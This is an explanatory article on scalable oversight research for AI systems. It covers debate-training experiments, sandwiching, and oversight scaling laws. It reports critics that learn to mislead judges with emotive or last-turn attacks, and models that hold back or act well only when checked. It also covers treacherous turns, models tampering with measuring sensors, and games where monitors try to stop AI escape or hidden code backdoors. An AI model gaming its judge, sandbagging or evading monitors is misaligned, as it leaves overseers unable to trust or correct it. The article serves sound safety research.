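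The researchers also instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions were easier to defend, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one only following a prompt.

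### Why the critics needed word limits

In early runs without a length limit, the critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whether the solution is right or wrong, both kinds of solution earn the same reward, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques over a set length. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which gave similar results. The limit offsets the critic's advantage of seeing the solution before choosing how to attack it, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

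Asking the critic to be honest did not help. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did by the end. It had learned the same habits as a critic instructed to attack, including quibbling over a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

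A further experiment suggests that the judge held the critic back. When the researchers rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it learned only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or been too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from it.

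### Better answers despite a misled judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to competition maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. As in the DeepMind experiment, the proposer's final accuracy was between those of a model trained only on the judge's approval and a model trained on correct answers.

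But in debates with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

Accuracy can keep rising in these conditions because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. In this experiment, the proposer made eight attempts at each problem and learned from how each attempt's reward compared with the average. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still pass four times as often as wrong ones (20% against 5%), so training still favours them. If the critic got the judge to reject every solution, this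 advantage would disappear.

Wells and colleagues treat their results only as encouraging signs. The results come from a single set of runs, and the team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. With a stronger judge, which was nearly perfect at the start, all the methods reached similar accuracy.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

Because training is expensive, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, the first study from the scalable oversight team at the research group Arcadia Alignment. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, without changing any model, and had a weak judge rate each solution alongside each of its critiques. Best-of-N selection takes N of the solutions and keeps the one the judge rates highest. They could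 also optimise the critic by keeping the critique that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

The following made-up ratings show how a critic can change which solution wins.

| Solution | Judge's rating alone | Rating after a strong critique |
|---|---|---|
| Polished but wrong | 90% | 30% |
| Untidy but correct | 80% | 70% |

A judge who sees only the solutions picks the wrong one. After the critiques, it picks the correct one.

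On programming problems, when solutions were selected by the judge's rating alone, accuracy fell as the number of candidate solutions grew, so judge hacking occurred without any training. Adding a critic reversed this trend. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the solver a similar amount of extra text for reasoning.

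However, optimising the critic made almost no difference. An ordinary prompted critique worked about as well as the most damaging one. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both sides improving together. Gould and colleagues do not consider this finding conclusive, because with only 28 problems in the main results, small benefits would have been hard to detect. Their debaters also could not reason privately, so critics often raised false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge distrust them.

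### What could explain the differences?

In all three studies, a critic improved the solver's answers under some conditions. The studies differ on what happened to the judge and whether the critic needs training.

Critique length may explain much of the difference between the two training experiments. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn (roughly 500 to 600 words), while Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words. Without a limit, the DeepMind critic also learned to mislead the judge.

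The difficulty of the problems matters too. An honest critic wins only when the solution is wrong. If 95% of the solutions are right, it wins 5% of the time and can do better only by misleading the judge. Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, so its critic had few real errors to find. But the DeepMind generator still got about a quarter of its problems wrong at its peak.

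The judges also behaved differently. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if the judge checks its claims. DeepMind's normal judge worked through the mathematics step by step, while Llama 3.1 8B was swayed by forceful language and DeepMind's weakened judge was also easily swayed. But a better judge may only delay the problem, since Wells and colleagues saw the same trend develop more slowly with their stronger judge.

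Wells and colleagues attribute their result partly to the critic having the last word. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, where the judge remained reliable.

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, while Gould and colleagues found that an unoptimised critic was enough. One explanation is that a solver in a long training run can learn what a fixed critic usually overlooks and exploit it on every later problem, whereas selection carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Selection also cannot produce behaviour that the model never showed before. If so, training the critic becomes important only after a lot of optimisation.

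### Errors that a judge makes every time

Averaging eight verdicts, as DeepMind did, reduces the effect of a judge's random mistakes. But if a certain phrase fools the judge every time, all eight verdicts are wrong and a wrong solution earns the full reward.

Such errors could also defeat debates in which the judge rules only on the last, narrowest disagreement. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. In the debate about how many primes there are below one million, suppose the judge is right about every number except 91, which it believes to be prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice can claim one prime too many and always place the extra one in the range that contains 91. Bob, the honest debater, can follow the error all the way down to 91,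 but the judge then sides with Alice and Bob loses.

People have systematic weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's case involved a cognitive bias, and they chose that side about 62% of the time. Only 13 of 194 written explanations mentioned a bias directly, and the people who wrote those 13 chose the biased side about as often as the rest. Judges who looked for inconsistencies chose it in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to show that this habit protects people.

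Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries of different judges might help, since a trick that fools one may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues tested this with several kinds of jury. When groups of people voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No jury of models became significantly more accurate, even with more members. When copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. In mixed panels, the minorities that started with the wrong answer switched more often.

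Nobody trained the debaters in these jury experiments. Training them to persuade a jury would reward arguments that fool most of its members. Models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce adversarial outputs, which suggests that such arguments exist.

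## What do these results say about supervising far more capable systems?

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody could check the answers. Developers want to use the schemes on systems whose work nobody can check, so they have to extrapolate.

### The argument for extrapolating

Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the essay that proposed sandwiching, also contains the basic argument. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

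1. A scheme lets supervisors get good work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts confirm the result.
2. The gap between those supervisors and that model resembles the gap between human experts and a future model, in every respect the scheme depends on.
3. The scheme will therefore work on the future model.

Cotra's own version of the argument is cautious. If the same tools worked in several domains and for supervisors at several levels of ability, without any help from the experts, she saw no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. She called this a starting assumption, and reaching a system far more capable than any expert would take many such steps.

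So far, no scheme has fully passed the first step. Bowman's participants, for example, remained well below the experts even when four participants combined their answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these schemes in production, so everyday use does not provide the missing evidence either.

Even complete success in these experiments might be weak evidence about much stronger systems. One sceptic wrote that he had always expected weak systems to be able to oversee other weak systems, so seeing it happen did not reassure him about superhuman ones. Suppose optimists had given an experiment a 95% chance of success and pessimists had given it 85%. Success would multiply the odds that the optimists are right by only 1.12, while failure would multiply the odds that the pessimists are right by 3.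 Experiments are most informative when the two groups expect different results, which probably requires larger gaps between supervisor and model, and longer training.

Researchers can partly test whether a scheme carries over from one gap to another. They could develop it on questions that ten-year-olds can judge, then apply it unchanged to questions that only people with doctorates can judge. If it worked in many such tests across different subjects, the second step of the argument would be more plausible. But these tests can't go beyond the level of human experts, because somebody has to score the results.

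### Conditions that might not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's essay. He didn't think such experiments were useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in an experiment and that its success might have depended on. He gave some examples:

- The model could not model human psychology in detail. A more capable one might work out which false argument a particular supervisor would believe.
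- Training applied only a little optimisation. The experiments on judge hacking show why this matters, since a judge who is reliable early in training can become unreliable later.
- The model faced the same kinds of situation in training and in testing. A very capable system may change its own surroundings. For instance, a model that learned to pick stocks by making small trades might later make trades large enough to move prices.

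Yudkowsky also warned against checking with the experts too many times. If an inadequate scheme has a 10% chance of passing the experts' check by luck, and researchers try ten such schemes, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. If they then used that scheme on a system that no expert can check, they would not find out that it had passed by luck.

### Does human feedback only reward what looks good?

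John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that any project judging its success entirely by human feedback is doomed. He argued that its outputs are optimised to look good to people, so they will look good to investors and other engineers. He therefore expected the least useful projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations.

Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of Cotra's proposal because it addresses this problem, provided the experts stay out of training completely. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody could find a solution that works across domains without a major conceptual advance. Cotra agreed about keeping the experts out, but replied that few people had tried, so the problem could be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard, and that trying might lead to the conceptual advance.

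Wentworth answered that people have worked on similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, but knows little law, works with a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. He expected the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a contract expert.

Another researcher replied that the owner could do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. That much study is too expensive for most contracts, but amplification might achieve something similar with many copies of a model. Wentworth doubted that many helpers who each think briefly can replace one person who thinks for a long time. Ought's experiments with short pieces of text weakly support his doubt.

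Nobody has yet solved sandwiching in the general form Wentworth had in mind. That fits his prediction, but there have been few full attempts, so it also fits Cotra's view that the difficulty is unknown.

Another objection concerned moral questions. If lay people and experts disagree about abortion, neither group is necessarily wrong, and there is no reason to train a model to reproduce the experts' view. Wentworth replied that such disputes matter less for safety than values that almost everyone shares but rarely states. Someone who asks for a fusion power plant design, for example, presumably doesn't want one that is easy to turn into a bomb. Sandwiching could test whether a model's advice reflects these unstated wishes, but where people's values conflict, there is no ground truth to test against.

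### Are useful tasks the right thing to study?

Evan Hubinger, who had proposed market making the year before, worried that most of the work in such projects would have little to do with supervision. A team trying to get good medical advice from GPT-3 would spend much of its time on problems specific to medicine. He preferred to work directly on getting models to say everything they know.

Cotra replied that a general call for honesty would encourage people to correct errors that any user could notice. She wanted them to work on cases where the model could do better than its trainers. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering. Both considered OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts a good example of what they wanted, since it used a particular task to study a general method.

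After Cotra wrote about how simple training methods might lead to AI systems taking over, a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, her earlier proposal. She answered that she was still fairly optimistic about it. Her post had deliberately assumed that developers would use naive safety methods. She thought that careful versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and that researchers could test them by sandwiching.

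### Models that do not try their best

Sandwiching relies on a model's answers to questions people can check being representative of its answers to questions they can't. A model that recognised when someone was checking could behave well only at those times. The extreme case is a "treacherous turn", in which a model with other goals acts helpfully during training and causes harm once it is free to do so.

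Cotra acknowledged that her projects were not designed to find such behaviour. She expected less capable models to show milder forms of it first, while the consequences were still small enough to study safely. She also noted that most other research on AI safety did not address the problem directly. That may justify working on sandwiching, but it doesn't make a model's good behaviour in a test stronger evidence.

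OpenAI had a similar concern in 2023, when it announced a project on supervising systems much smarter than people. In a note quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, it said the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training might stop being true.

A model that holds back can also make a supervision scheme look better than it is. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and the model trained under the scheme scores 70%. To estimate the model's best possible score, researchers train a copy on correct answers, and it scores 75%. The scheme appears to have closed two-thirds of the gap between the supervisor's score and the model's best. But if the copy held back and could have scored 90%, the scheme closed only one-third of the gap.

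Researchers can study deception by creating it on purpose. According to *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, OpenAI's 2023 plan included training misaligned models and confirming that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. In one possible test, developers train a model to delete a forbidden file without getting caught. A few developers know about the test and can check whether the file is gone, but the people overseeing the model don't know and can't check. If the file disappears and the overseers notice nothing, their method has failed.

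If supervisors catch an artificially misaligned model, the result is harder to interpret than if they miss it, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that develops by itself. In TrojAI, a benchmark for detecting hidden behaviour that researchers have planted in models, one method did well by searching only for simple triggers, since most of the planted triggers were simple. A model told to deceive may also put little effort into it or stop, as the generator did in DeepMind's debate experiment. Tests on artificially misaligned models can therefore reveal a method's weaknesses and show how often it catches particular kinds of misbehaviour, but not whether real misbehaviour will be of those kinds.

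Yudkowsky thought the deeper problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking. It clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model apply it. He thought better tools for looking inside models might give some warning of deception, but expected the warnings to stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools. Hubinger thought it would be too late by then, and wanted to use the tools earlier to keep training from producing such a model. Cotra was wary of training models to score well on these tools, because they might learn to do so without becoming honest.

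### Does oversight get harder as the gap grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to quantify how well an overseer can supervise a far more capable system. The researchers had up to 14 language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to detect, judge or contain an opponent.

| Game | How the overseer wins | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers vote out a secret killer before it eliminates too many of them | 13.5% |
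| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after reading two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The points measure general capability. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings. The researchers also gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If these are G for the overseer and H for its opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

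1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general capability, and used them to estimate the success of oversight at larger capability gaps. The estimates generally fall further as the overseen system grows stronger.

Debate's score of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's apparent lead over them is misleading.

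The estimates also go beyond what the researchers observed. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two models 400 points apart ever played each other. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents succeeded barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest reviewers. The estimate that reviewers would win only 10% of the time comes from extending the fitted lines. Stronger models did better in this game because more of their hidden faults worked as intended, but the working faults were no harder to detect.

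Other limitations make the exact percentages doubtful. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they deceived only because a prompt told them to. The measure of general capability relies on people's preferences, so it may stop working when people can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

The trends among the tested models are probably more useful. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better. In Mafia, both sides improved with capability, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster. Developers therefore cannot assume that a scheme that works for one task will work as well for another.

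The researchers also used these ratings to calculate when a chain of overseers does better than direct oversight. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 76% of the time, and both sides' skill at the game rises one point for each point of general capability. Against a system 500 points stronger, the overseer would win 15% of the time. With one intermediate overseer halfway between them, each step would succeed 43% of the time, and both would succeed 18% of the time. Adding a second intermediate overseer would lower the chance that every step succeeds to 16%. If equally capable players each won half their games, direct oversight would succeed 5% of the time, and adding one intermediate overseer would lower this to 4%.

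The 400-point estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game. If they are even roughly right, adding more overseers will not fix a scheme that gives the overseer too small an advantage.

### Fewer experts above the model

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and these are becoming harder to find. Vellum, an AI tooling company, reports that OpenAI's September 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra is 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that most skilled non-experts get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond as a "legacy" test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems.

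GPQA's answers are still useful as ground truth, and most people still know too little to answer its questions. But if a model already gets 96% right when simply asked, a supervision scheme can improve its score by at most four points. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Experimenters could tell the model to defend wrong answers, but then they would be testing pretended deception again. Elasky and colleagues had similar trouble finding suitable problems for their debates, because most of the benchmarks they looked at were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers.

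High scores on short questions do not show that models outperform experts in all of their work. The best model scored only 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of specialist work in fields such as chip design, biology and law. Specialist companies helped write its 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). On *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific images, the best model answered 64% of the 161 tasks correctly on all three attempts.

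These low scores alone do not make the tasks suitable for sandwiching. Experimenters would first have to check that the model is capable of the tasks and that experts do better. They would also have to work quickly. Kan and colleagues published an update with several newer models less than four weeks after introducing their benchmark, and a study with human participants can take that long to set up.

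### Ground truth without experts

If no expert is better than the model, experimenters need some other way to find out whether an answer is right.

| Source of ground truth | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step of a proof | Whether the formal statement means what the supervisor intended |
| Program tests | A computer runs the code and compares the results with the correct ones | Faults that none of the tests trigger |
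| Later outcomes | Researchers wait and see what happens | Harm that appears later or that the model conceals |
| Withheld information | Experimenters hide a document or plant an error | Whether supervisors could cope with material they do not understand |

Formal proofs are the most reliable of these because the check does not depend on how capable the model is. But few questions outside mathematics and computing have a formal version, and someone still has to write that version correctly.

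Program tests cover more practical work, but passing them does not show that a program is safe. In Backdoor Code, a hidden fault counted only if the program still passed its original tests and gave a wrong result on an input the opponent had chosen. A model that knew or could guess the tests for real software could hide a fault that passes them too.

Cotra suggested using outcomes to check a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could train one copy on feedback from analysts and another on how the stocks performed over the following year, then compare them. If the first copy did much worse, the analysts' feedback would not be bringing out the model's full ability.

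Judging predictions by their outcomes takes time. Luck also affects the results, so it takes about 400 independent predictions to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 55% one. Cotra was uneasy about using outcomes to train very capable models, because such a model might eventually interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

Experimenters can use withheld information with models of any ability, as long as the model cannot work out what the experimenters know. But this method does not test the case where supervisors have all the facts and can't understand them.

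Cotra also proposed giving the same AI assistance to experts and to ordinary people, then training one model on each group's feedback. If the assistance makes individual expertise unnecessary, the two models should behave alike. Researchers can run this test without knowing the correct answers, but agreement does not prove that either group is right, since both may have accepted the same mistake from the assistant.

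All these checks work best on questions with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings on programs and puzzles carry over to fuzzier work. Applying the results to a far more capable model's plan for a new economic policy, for example, means assuming that the scheme will still work when the gap between model and supervisor is larger and the question has a less definite answer.

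Cotra's most speculative suggestion was to study how a model reaches its decisions, starting with AlphaGo Zero. Researchers would build tools that let professional Go players examine the program and learn from it. The players' game results would show whether they had learned anything. Financial analysts could later use similar tools on a stock-picking model to see whether it was really trying to pick the best stocks.
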